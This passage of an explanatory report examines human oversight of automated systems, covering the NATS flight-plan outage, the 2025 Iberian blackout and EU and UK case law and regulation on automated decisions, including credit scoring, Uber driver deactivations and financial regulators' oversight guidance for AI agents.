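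A backup on separate hardware with its own power supply took over, applied the same logic to the same plan, and stopped too. Both had shut down within 20 seconds. Separate hardware protects against a broken machine, but not against a gap in software that both machines run. FirstEnergy's backup had similarly failed because it inherited the stalled program.

The shutdown prevented the program from passing on false data, but also stopped it from passing on correct data. The older system held plans for the next four hours, and these grew less accurate as airlines changed their flights. Staff could type in new plans and changes by hand, but at peak times the program handles more than 800 plans an hour, and NATS considers it impractical to keep enough trained people on standby to match that.

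NATS therefore limited traffic to what the typists and controllers could safely handle. It allowed a total of 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. It put the first limit at about 75% of expected demand, which implies a normal figure of roughly 480 flights an hour. At the lowest point, then, the limit was about 6% of normal:

30 / 480 ≈ 0.06

More aircraft than that were flying, because the limits did not apply to flights already in the air or arriving from outside Europe. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated, and NATS recorded no safety incidents. But the disruption affected nearly 750,000 passengers, according to the Jersey Evening Post's account of an interim review for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator.

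In the late 1990s NATS staff did most of this processing by hand. Software took over most of it in 2004, and the program that failed had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without causing a delay. NATS could not use the old method at modern volumes, even though its staff still knew how to enter a plan.

The engineers took a long time to find the cause. They restarted the software at 08:59. When that and other attempts failed, they needed a specialist to restart the hardware. The specialist was working remotely, drove through heavy traffic and reached the building at 11:47. NATS contacted the manufacturer at 12:39. By 12:58 the manufacturer had told staff how to set aside the message that caused the failure, although nobody yet knew why it had done so. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

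NATS accepts that calling the manufacturer earlier would probably have shortened the failure. NATS owned and ran the program, but the people who understood it best worked for another company. An independent panel later gave the CAA 34 recommendations, Computer Weekly reports, and one lesson was to involve suppliers much sooner.

NATS also argues that the program could not skip a difficult plan, because controllers need to know about every flight. They do, but a program can set a plan aside for a person without deleting it. The log recorded that something had gone wrong but did not identify the plan responsible. If it had, staff might have entered that one flight by hand that morning and left the rest to the software. The program had nothing like the German banks' yellow light, so it could only process every plan or leave them all to people.

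### Twenty-two seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators convened by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe driven by excessive voltage.

Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. But while running, many of them also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a generator disconnects, the voltage rises further, which may cause the next one to disconnect. Staff can counteract this by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that also absorb reactive power.

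People had set rules before the blackout that left little room for error. Spain allowed the voltage on its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains. The margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection was therefore five kilovolts or zero. The rules also required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output rather than in response to the voltage.

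On the evening of 27 April, the day before the blackout, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable, and another unit replaced it overnight. The next morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, checked the grid's security and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), which presents the panel's earlier factual findings.

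Power began to swing back and forth across the grid at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Spanish and French operators reconnected lines and reduced the flow between the two countries. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

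The voltage then rose quickly, and the rest happened automatically:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
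| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power |

Only 22 seconds passed between the first of these disconnections and the moment the grid lost synchronism with Europe. Staff had to decide which reactors to connect and then switch them manually, and the panel concluded that they could not do so in time. An attentive operator with perfect information would probably have failed too, unlike in Ohio.

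The operators had more influence earlier in the day. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the American electricity research institute EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning. EPRI warns that so many actions can make it harder to keep track of the grid. It also found that fewer generating units able to control voltage were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

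Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies, paid for EPRI's review, and they had an interest in directing attention towards the grid operator. The panel found that several large conventional generators had provided less voltage support than expected under the rules. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, but its members included people from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator. EPRI and the panel nevertheless agree that poor voltage control was central to the failure.

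UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* rejects some commentators' claims that the amount of renewable energy or a lack of inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) caused the blackout. It quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronised.

The tracing condition is difficult to apply here. The people who wrote the voltage rules, set the generators' protection, scheduled the power stations and calmed the swings each controlled one part of what happened. The effort to calm the swings even achieved its aim. The panel's job was to find technical causes, and it left questions of liability to national authorities. Its list of causes does not show whether anyone understood how the parts would act together.

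### Protection that needs no operator

Automatic disconnection spread the Spanish blackout, but it can also act faster than any person. In 2003 the cascade spread through most of the affected area in about three minutes, and the task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

Relays limited the damage. More than 508 generating units at 265 power stations shut down, many of them because their protection systems detected conditions that might harm them. A generator that disconnects before its turbine blades break can help to restart the grid. At 16:10:45 relays finished separating the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid without any operator taking part, and most places on the other side kept their power.

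Relays also disconnected blocks of customers as the frequency fell, which is known as load shedding. They cut about 25,000 megawatts across the affected states and Ontario. In New England they cut about 1,100 megawatts, and most of that region, together with Canada's Maritime Provinces, kept power as a stable island separate from the rest of the grid. A dispatcher choosing districts one by one could not have acted fast enough to do this. Leaving operators out of those seconds therefore took away no control they could have used, because people control a relay through its settings.

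However, those settings were often poor. Many relays in 2003 had a backup setting meant to catch distant short circuits. It reacted to heavy loads as if they were short circuits, so relays disconnected healthy lines and the blackout spread faster. The task force noted that this also gave operators less time to recognise and contain the problem. Some generators disconnected unnecessarily, which made load shedding less effective.

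In Spain, some generators disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Load shedding worked as designed but failed to keep the grid running. Its designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, in which cutting off customers restores the balance between supply and demand. But EPRI points out that cutting off customers can make an overvoltage worse, because a line that carries less power tends to have a higher voltage.

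These failures are a reason for people to test and coordinate the settings in advance, not to put an operator back into the sequence. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load when the voltage fell. The task force thought that such a scheme might have prevented the blackout even while FirstEnergy's operators were still unaware of the danger.

### Where AI could advise and where it would have to act

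Control rooms already use advisory software that simulates what would happen if the next line or power station failed, and staff decide how to respond. According to EPRI, these tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them. An operator who switches several pieces of equipment within a few minutes can therefore act before the software has analysed the earlier changes. EPRI adds that the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

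An AI system that only recommended actions would leave the decisions to the operator. In Spain, it might have helped between 12:22, when the second set of swings ended, and 12:32. It could have warned that the steps taken to calm the swings had left too little room for the voltage to rise, and suggested reconnecting some reactors. It would not have helped in the final 22 seconds, because someone would still have had to read the advice and carry it out.

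To help in those seconds, the system would need permission to switch equipment by itself. Staff might formally be on the loop, but they could not veto an action that took effect before they read about it. Their real control would be deciding beforehand which equipment the system could switch and within what limits.

Conventional automation may be enough for this task. None of the panel's recommendations that Power Magazine lists calls for AI. They include generators that respond to voltage by themselves and automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit, an energy trade publication, describes the reactor control more cautiously, as something that needs detailed analysis and possibly a common European approach. A controller that connects a reactor at a fixed voltage is much easier to test than an AI model that chooses among hundreds of switching actions. An AI model might be useful in planning,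 which is slower and lets engineers compare the model's suggestions with their own studies.

The Ohio failure could happen with any software that advises staff, with or without AI. Staff who are used to the software warning them about problems will probably assume nothing is wrong when no warning appears. A control room could guard against this by having a separate program send a test event every few minutes and sound an alarm if the advisory software gives no warning.

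### Restarting and running the service by hand

People take over much of the work after a blackout. Spanish staff rebuilt the grid using the lines to France and Morocco and power stations that can start without outside electricity (a black start). Several black starts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and staff had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone links failed at some power stations and local distribution companies. Portugal's grid was back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's main grid by about 04:00.

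To make sure the grid can restart, the panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years and joint training for the companies that have to restore it together. In Britain, the interim review for the CAA found no sign that the organisations involved had ever rehearsed a failure of this size, as the Jersey Evening Post reported.

Rehearsal would not have solved NATS's main problem, though. Its staff were fully rostered and knew how to enter flight plans, but each person could enter only a limited number an hour. Whether people can work without a system therefore depends partly on how much work there is. A drill in which a clerk correctly enters ten plans is weak evidence that staff could cope with a bank holiday with hundreds of flights an hour.

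NATS could increase its manual capacity by paying trained staff to stand by. If one person could enter 10 plans an hour (an invented figure), matching the automatic peak of 800 an hour would take 80 people on every shift, and they would have had nothing to do between 2018 and 2023. If the software could set aside a single faulty plan, one person would be enough.

Grid operators can't use that remedy during a cascade, which happens in seconds, because a relay has no slower manual version. They can keep a larger reserve, as Spain could have done by scheduling more generators that control voltage. Customers pay for that reserve every day, even when nobody needs it, so regulators and grid companies have to decide how much to buy before they know what will fail.

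## Court rulings and laws on human review and contesting decisions

A wrongly refused loan or blocked account usually comes to light only when the affected person challenges it, whereas a large blackout leads to an official inquiry even if no customer complains. When someone challenges a refusal or a block, a court can make the company show what its staff did before confirming the software's decision. Lawmakers have also tried to define in advance how much a reviewer must do and what affected people can demand.

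### A ban on decisions without people

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

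A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must set out its own safeguards.

The word "solely" in Article 22 could let a bank avoid the duty to offer a real review by carrying out a token one. Suppose the bank's software refuses two applicants. One refusal goes out automatically, and a reviewer spends a minute confirming the other. If that minute counts as human involvement, only the first applicant can use Article 22 to demand a proper review. Courts have responded by looking for an earlier automated step that effectively settled the matter, and by asking what the reviewer contributed.

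### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from Schufa, the German credit agency. She asked Schufa to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. However, a lender generally cannot explain a score that it did not calculate, so an applicant could ask both companies and still not learn how the score was calculated.

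A German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision. The Court answered that there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, so the score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban that companies must obey even if no affected person invokes it.

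The ruling depended on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice took this finding as given, so its judgment is not independent evidence of how bank staff behave. The German bankers' claim that people still decide may be true mainly in unusual cases.

Under the test, Schufa's legal position is affected by how a bank's staff use its scores. Schufa could argue that it only supplied information if advisers often approved applicants with low scores, but if they almost never do, an adviser's signature on the refusal doesn't change Schufa's position.

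The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. Other authorities have since applied Article 22 to similar systems. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several, including a German court that ordered Schufa in November 2025 to explain how it calculates individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

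### What a refused customer can find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had failed to do so. The agency still gave her no further information, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had already received enough.

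She sued again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment the phone operator used had found the opposite. The agency had apparently explained a different result from the one that led the operator to refuse her the contract.

The Vienna court asked what a company has to explain and whether trade secrets limit that duty. The Court of Justice held that the affected person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

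An invented scoring rule shows how this could help:

score = 40 + (2 × years at current address) − (15 × missed payments)

Suppose an applicant needs 45 points to pass. With five years at their address and one missed payment, they score 35. The agency could tell them that they would have scored 50 without the missed payment. If a former tenant with the same name owed that payment, the applicant would know what to contest.

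Real models use many more factors, so dozens of changes might have reversed a refusal. A company that mentions only one could choose the least embarrassing. The Court did not settle how many of these changes a company must disclose.

The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The ruling makes it harder for a company to refuse access on the grounds that its supplier owns the scoring method, but the applicant may still not see that method.

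The judgment of February 2025 sent the dispute back to the court in Vienna more than five years after the federal court's ruling. Most people would not pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long.

### Two employees in Uber's risk team

The Dutch cases against Uber dealt more directly with human reviewers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud by drivers, and deactivated an account only if two employees agreed. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated argued that the decision was automated and asked for an explanation of it. The Amsterdam District Court rejected their argument because the two employees had made the final choice.

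In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned this. It found the human review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in a passage quoted by Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before deactivating their accounts. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* records that Uber had also told the drivers its decisions were final, with no possibility of reactivation.

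The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same procedure because the first accepted that people had made the final decision, while the second wanted evidence that they had assessed the case. Neither court watched the employees at work, so the appeal ruling shows only that Uber could not prove a real check had taken place. This makes rubber-stamping likely but does not show how often it happened. Two signatures are also weak evidence of extra care, since the pairs Skitka studied did no better than people working alone.

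The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day. One concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. In 2021, a Dutch court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. This was the first time a court in the Netherlands had recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). On appeal, drivers also wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the company. The Court of Appeal ordered Ola to explain how it used the score and the profile. The other case concerned how Uber matched drivers to passengers, set prices and calculated ratings.

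Those two cases covered decisions that drivers can hardly see. If software sends a driver fewer good journeys, the driver notices only that the evening is quiet, whereas a driver whose account stops working knows that something has happened.

The deactivated drivers won on appeal but did not immediately get their explanation from Uber. The Court of Appeal had rejected Uber's reliance on trade secrets, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a database entry by the EU agency Eurofound. But in October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling. The drivers' union ADCU reported the penalties in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

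### Britain's test and the EU's unfinished amendment

UK law now includes an explicit test of whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it.

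Britain also dropped its general ban on making significant decisions without human involvement. A company can now automate most of these decisions if it informs the affected person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. British law defines human involvement more explicitly than EU law does, and it allows companies to decide without it in more circumstances.

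The EU has not amended its own Article 22, but the European Commission proposed doing so in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. PPC Land reports that the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state that a company may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception easier to use, since a lender could no longer lose a case simply because it had staff who could read applications.

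The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the two agree, the current Article 22 and the judgments on it apply.

### Stricter rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 covers people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent.

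The Directive's other duties also cover decisions that software merely supports, so they avoid the difficulty with "solely". Workers can demand an explanation and a review of such decisions, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers. It must also employ enough people to oversee the system, give them the training and authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. This last protection addresses the kind of pressure that some Amazon managers and Polish job advisers faced when their superiors discouraged overrides.

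Even if the law required a human to decide, two employees could still just click "agree", and courts would again have to examine what they knew and did. The requirement could also delay urgent decisions. If a thief logs in to a courier's account, software could block the account within seconds, while waiting for an employee might leave the courier worse off. A platform could reduce the delay by keeping staff on duty at night, but small platforms may find that expensive.

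Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many were slow. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported in August that the Czech government had published a draft whose main provisions were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. *From gig to guarantee*, an undated article by the law firm CMS, says that Hungary had taken no steps. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes new German measures against undeclared work in platform delivery, but notes that they do not implement the Directive. The German debate has increasingly narrowed to whether platform workers are legally employees, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, which could draw attention away from the rules on algorithms.

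Unlike the GDPR, a directive normally gives people no rights against a private company until their country has put it into national law. A courier in a country that missed the deadline may therefore still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

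High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those that assess people's creditworthiness or make decisions about platform workers' accounts, and safety components used in running electricity, gas and water supplies. Article 14 of the Act does not require a human to approve each loan or each switching action on a power grid, so it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when needed. Design alone cannot make oversight work, because a bank could buy software with an excellent override function and still give reviewers one minute per file.

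Many older bank and grid systems fall outside the EU AI Act because it excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. An ordinary relay is one example, and a lending program that rejects everyone below a fixed income is probably another. Article 22 of the GDPR still covers the lending program because that article depends on the effect on the applicant, not the technology.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law more quickly than the part on data protection, postponed them just before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, worker management and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. No court can yet rule on whether a bank's or grid company's oversight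 satisfies Article 14.

### A courier's appeal, step by step

Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision, requires more than a legal right. It has five parts: notice of the decision, reasons for it, a way to challenge it, a reviewer with the power to change the outcome, and a remedy.

Suppose a courier breaks their phone during a shift and borrows a friend's to finish the shift. The platform's software detects one account on two phones, flags it as rented out to someone else, and blocks it.

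The courier first needs notice, because when an app stops offering deliveries, the cause could be a block, a fault or a slow evening. Under the Platform Work Directive, the courier should receive a written statement by the day the block takes effect.

The statement also has to give reasons that the worker can respond to. Uber told its drivers only that they had broken its terms by committing fraud, so they could do little but deny it. If the platform says that two phones used the account on Friday evening, a courier who borrowed a friend's phone while their own was being repaired knows to send the repair receipt and the friend's number.

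The courier then needs somewhere to send them. A web form that accepts no attachments, or a chatbot that repeats the platform's terms, would stop the appeal at this step. The Directive requires platforms to provide a contact person workers can discuss the decision with.

Someone has to read the receipt, know that couriers sometimes borrow phones, and have the authority to unblock the account. The reviewer may not be that person. If the reviewer can only run the fraud software again, it will probably produce the same result, since the two log-ins are still in its data. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator adopted a similar requirement in 2026, under which appeals must reach a human with the authority to reverse the outcome.

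Finally, the courier needs a remedy. A courier who earns a hypothetical €400 a week loses €800 if the platform takes two weeks to answer. The Directive requires a platform to correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights, or to pay compensation if it cannot, but whether the courier can recover the €800 may depend on national law. The platform should also remove the fraud flag, because otherwise another broken phone could get the courier permanently banned.

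A weakness in any one part can make the others useless. If each part works for 80% of couriers, and the failures are independent, the share who get all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So only about a third of wrongly blocked couriers would get their accounts and money back, even though each part looks fairly good by itself.

Laws differ in how much they specify about contesting decisions. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) distinguishes rights that set precise steps from rights that leave the procedure to the company, and laws that only guarantee a process from laws that specify when the challenger should win. The GDPR's right to contest is vague about the steps and offers little beyond a process. American rules on credit card billing errors are much more exact. A customer has 60 days to object in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the objection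 within 30 days and resolve it within 90.

Precise rules are easier to enforce, and a courier can tell when the platform has broken one. But they can also encourage the platform to do no more than meet the deadline, by sending a prompt reply with no substance. The Directive sets a two-week limit and also requires the reply to be adequately substantiated.

### When a successful appeal changes one account

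The main objection to relying on appeals is that they don't change the system. Suppose the platform's software blocks 1,000 couriers in a month, of whom 50 appeal and 40 win. Those 40 return to work, but the rule about two phones stays in place and blocks other couriers the next month. Correcting 40 accounts may cost the platform less than improving the software. The couriers who win are also likely to be those with time, confidence and a good command of the language, who may not be the ones the system harms most.

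Better design can turn some individual challenges into corrections of the system. Almada (2019), in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making*, argues for "contestability by design", in which developers make room for challenges throughout a system's life, not only after it has made a decision. The courier's platform could record why each appeal succeeded and change its rule after ten cases involving borrowed phones. The Directive similarly requires platforms that have infringed workers' rights to take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may include modifying or abandoning the system. Kaminski and Urban likewise propose the right to contest as an addition to rules about whole systems.

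Workers can also combine their complaints. More than 170 French Uber drivers went to a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained on their behalf to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch regulator took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

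This case concerned different deactivations from the ones the two risk-team employees had approved. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The finding covered Uber's practice between 2018 and 2022, so it applied to far more drivers than those who had complained.

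Uber disputes part of this and is appealing. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published a total.

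The Dutch regulator says that Uber has since stopped the practice. This supports the view that collective challenges can change a system, but the fine cannot have caused the change if the practice ended in 2022. The complaint, the lawsuits or Uber's own plans may have caused it. The process was also slow, and its result could still be reversed. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. The fine also does not repay the drivers' lost earnings. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

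Collective challenges depend on individual rights. The group's case started with drivers who asked Uber for their own data. This dependence is one reason some researchers oppose the EU's planned changes to the GDPR. Turki (2026) reports on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The institute works for trade unions, which have an interest in keeping those rights, but the Uber cases support its concern.

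### Decisions nobody contests

Court cases come from people who knew about a decision, suspected it was wrong and had the means to fight it, and many people do not get that far. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, almost 40% of residents did not know they could demand human intervention in automated decisions about them, PPC Land reports. Some of the others presumably know about the right but would not recognise an automated decision. A borrower charged slightly more, or a courier offered slightly worse routes by an app, may never suspect there is anything to contest.

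A company may also settle its weakest cases privately, so that published rulings mostly cover disputes it expected to win or thought worth fighting. A lack of complaints may mean that the system makes few mistakes, or that it explains its decisions too poorly for anyone to identify them.

Couriers appealed 50 of the platform's 1,000 blocks and won 40 of those appeals, which shows that at least 40 blocks were wrong. Even if the ten failed appeals were all decided correctly, the true number could be anywhere from 40 to 990, because nobody has examined the other 950 blocks. Narrowing that range would require checking a random sample of the uncontested blocks.

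## How supervisors and auditors test human oversight

Companies have little reason to re-examine decisions that nobody has contested. A supervisor, such as the public authority that oversees banks, can ask them to, and an auditor can check a sample of decisions without waiting for a refused applicant to sue. Both need a way to tell whether a human reviewer corrects the software's mistakes or simply approves whatever it decides.

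### Ability, authority and incentive

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a detailed attempt by financial regulators to set a standard. The Board published this draft in June and a final text in October. The document lists 12 voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other firms, and the tenth concerns human oversight. In the draft, the Board calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as a better decision, a prevented harm or redress for someone the system has wronged.

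A bank can document its reviewers' ability, authority and incentive with training records, job descriptions and pay rules. Showing that their oversight helps is much harder, because the bank has to know what happened to the decisions the software got wrong.

The Board's conditions resemble the four that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The Board's "authority" is close to their "causal power", and its "ability" covers knowing enough and being alert enough to act. But the Board replaces their condition about the reviewer's intentions with one about the employer's incentives, which an auditor can check more easily. A bank that pays reviewers for each file they clear would do badly on this test. The Board suggests rewarding the quality of their decisions instead.

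In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS says organisations too readily assume that automation does not influence the judgement of the people overseeing their systems. It cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. An auditor should therefore not accept seniority as proof that someone can oversee a system effectively.

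Organisations also assume that the people overseeing a system have authority over it. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even staff who can override a system may be afraid to, in case the system was right. Loan reviewers can blame the software if they confirm a wrong refusal, but not if they approve a bad loan against its recommendation.

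Another mistaken assumption is that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. From 2017, police in Durham used software to rate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers still made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is acting by itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This may be the most useful idea in the list for an auditor, because the bank would then have to show that its reviewers change outcomes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required much the same of Uber.

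Reviewers' ability to oversee a system also depends on the company that built it. Boeing expected software on the 737 MAX to adjust the aircraft's stabiliser while pilots dealt with anything unusual. But the pilots were inadequately trained and had little insight into the software, and they struggled to override it in the emergencies that led to two fatal crashes. The Financial Stability Board wants banks to check, before buying an AI system, whether its supplier designed it so that staff can oversee it.

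The Dutch data protection authority drew up a tool in 2025 to help organisations examine their arrangements for human intervention. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can make a person's part in a decision merely symbolic.

### Six forms of oversight

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board lists six common forms of human oversight and lets firms choose among them based on the risk, what is technically possible and the resources required.

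| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | A health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Oversee a system with the help of other AI | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to a person |
| Human in command | Set the system's limits and degree of autonomy | An AI agent |
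| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and provide redress | A customer appeals against a loan refusal |

A lender should probably combine several of these forms of oversight because each catches different mistakes. For example, it can use a kill switch to stop a faulty program from refusing everyone and an appeals desk to correct a single wrong refusal.

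The least familiar form is "AI in the loop", which the Board expects firms may need as they run more AI systems than their staff can watch. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge". Such a tool leaves staff with less to watch, but they may come to assume that no alert means no problem, as the grid operators in Ohio did when their alarms froze. A judge built on the same model as the system it assesses could also miss the same errors, much as the backup at NATS failed on the same flight plan as the main program.

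The Board insists that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. That seems right for the firm, which chose the arrangement. But an employee who sees only what the monitoring software flags could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

The Board's advice on outside suppliers raises a similar difficulty. If a supplier won't reveal enough about its model, the Board suggests compensating with more testing, lower-risk uses or more intense human oversight, though it calls such measures sub-optimal. More testing makes sense, but adding reviewers will help only if they have information the model lacks.

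### When an AI agent has to ask

AI agents make these arrangements harder to apply because they take many steps between an instruction and a result. In the June draft, the Board suggested listing the actions an agent may never take and those that need a person's approval. For payments, it suggested requiring one or two people to authorise any transaction above a certain value, and giving agents no access to payment systems so that a person carries out the transaction.

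The final text goes further than the June proposals. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Board calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must seek human approval. The June proposals already included approval for large transactions, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), but the Board offered it as one of many steps a firm might take. In October it said that firms should set such triggers. The practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes.

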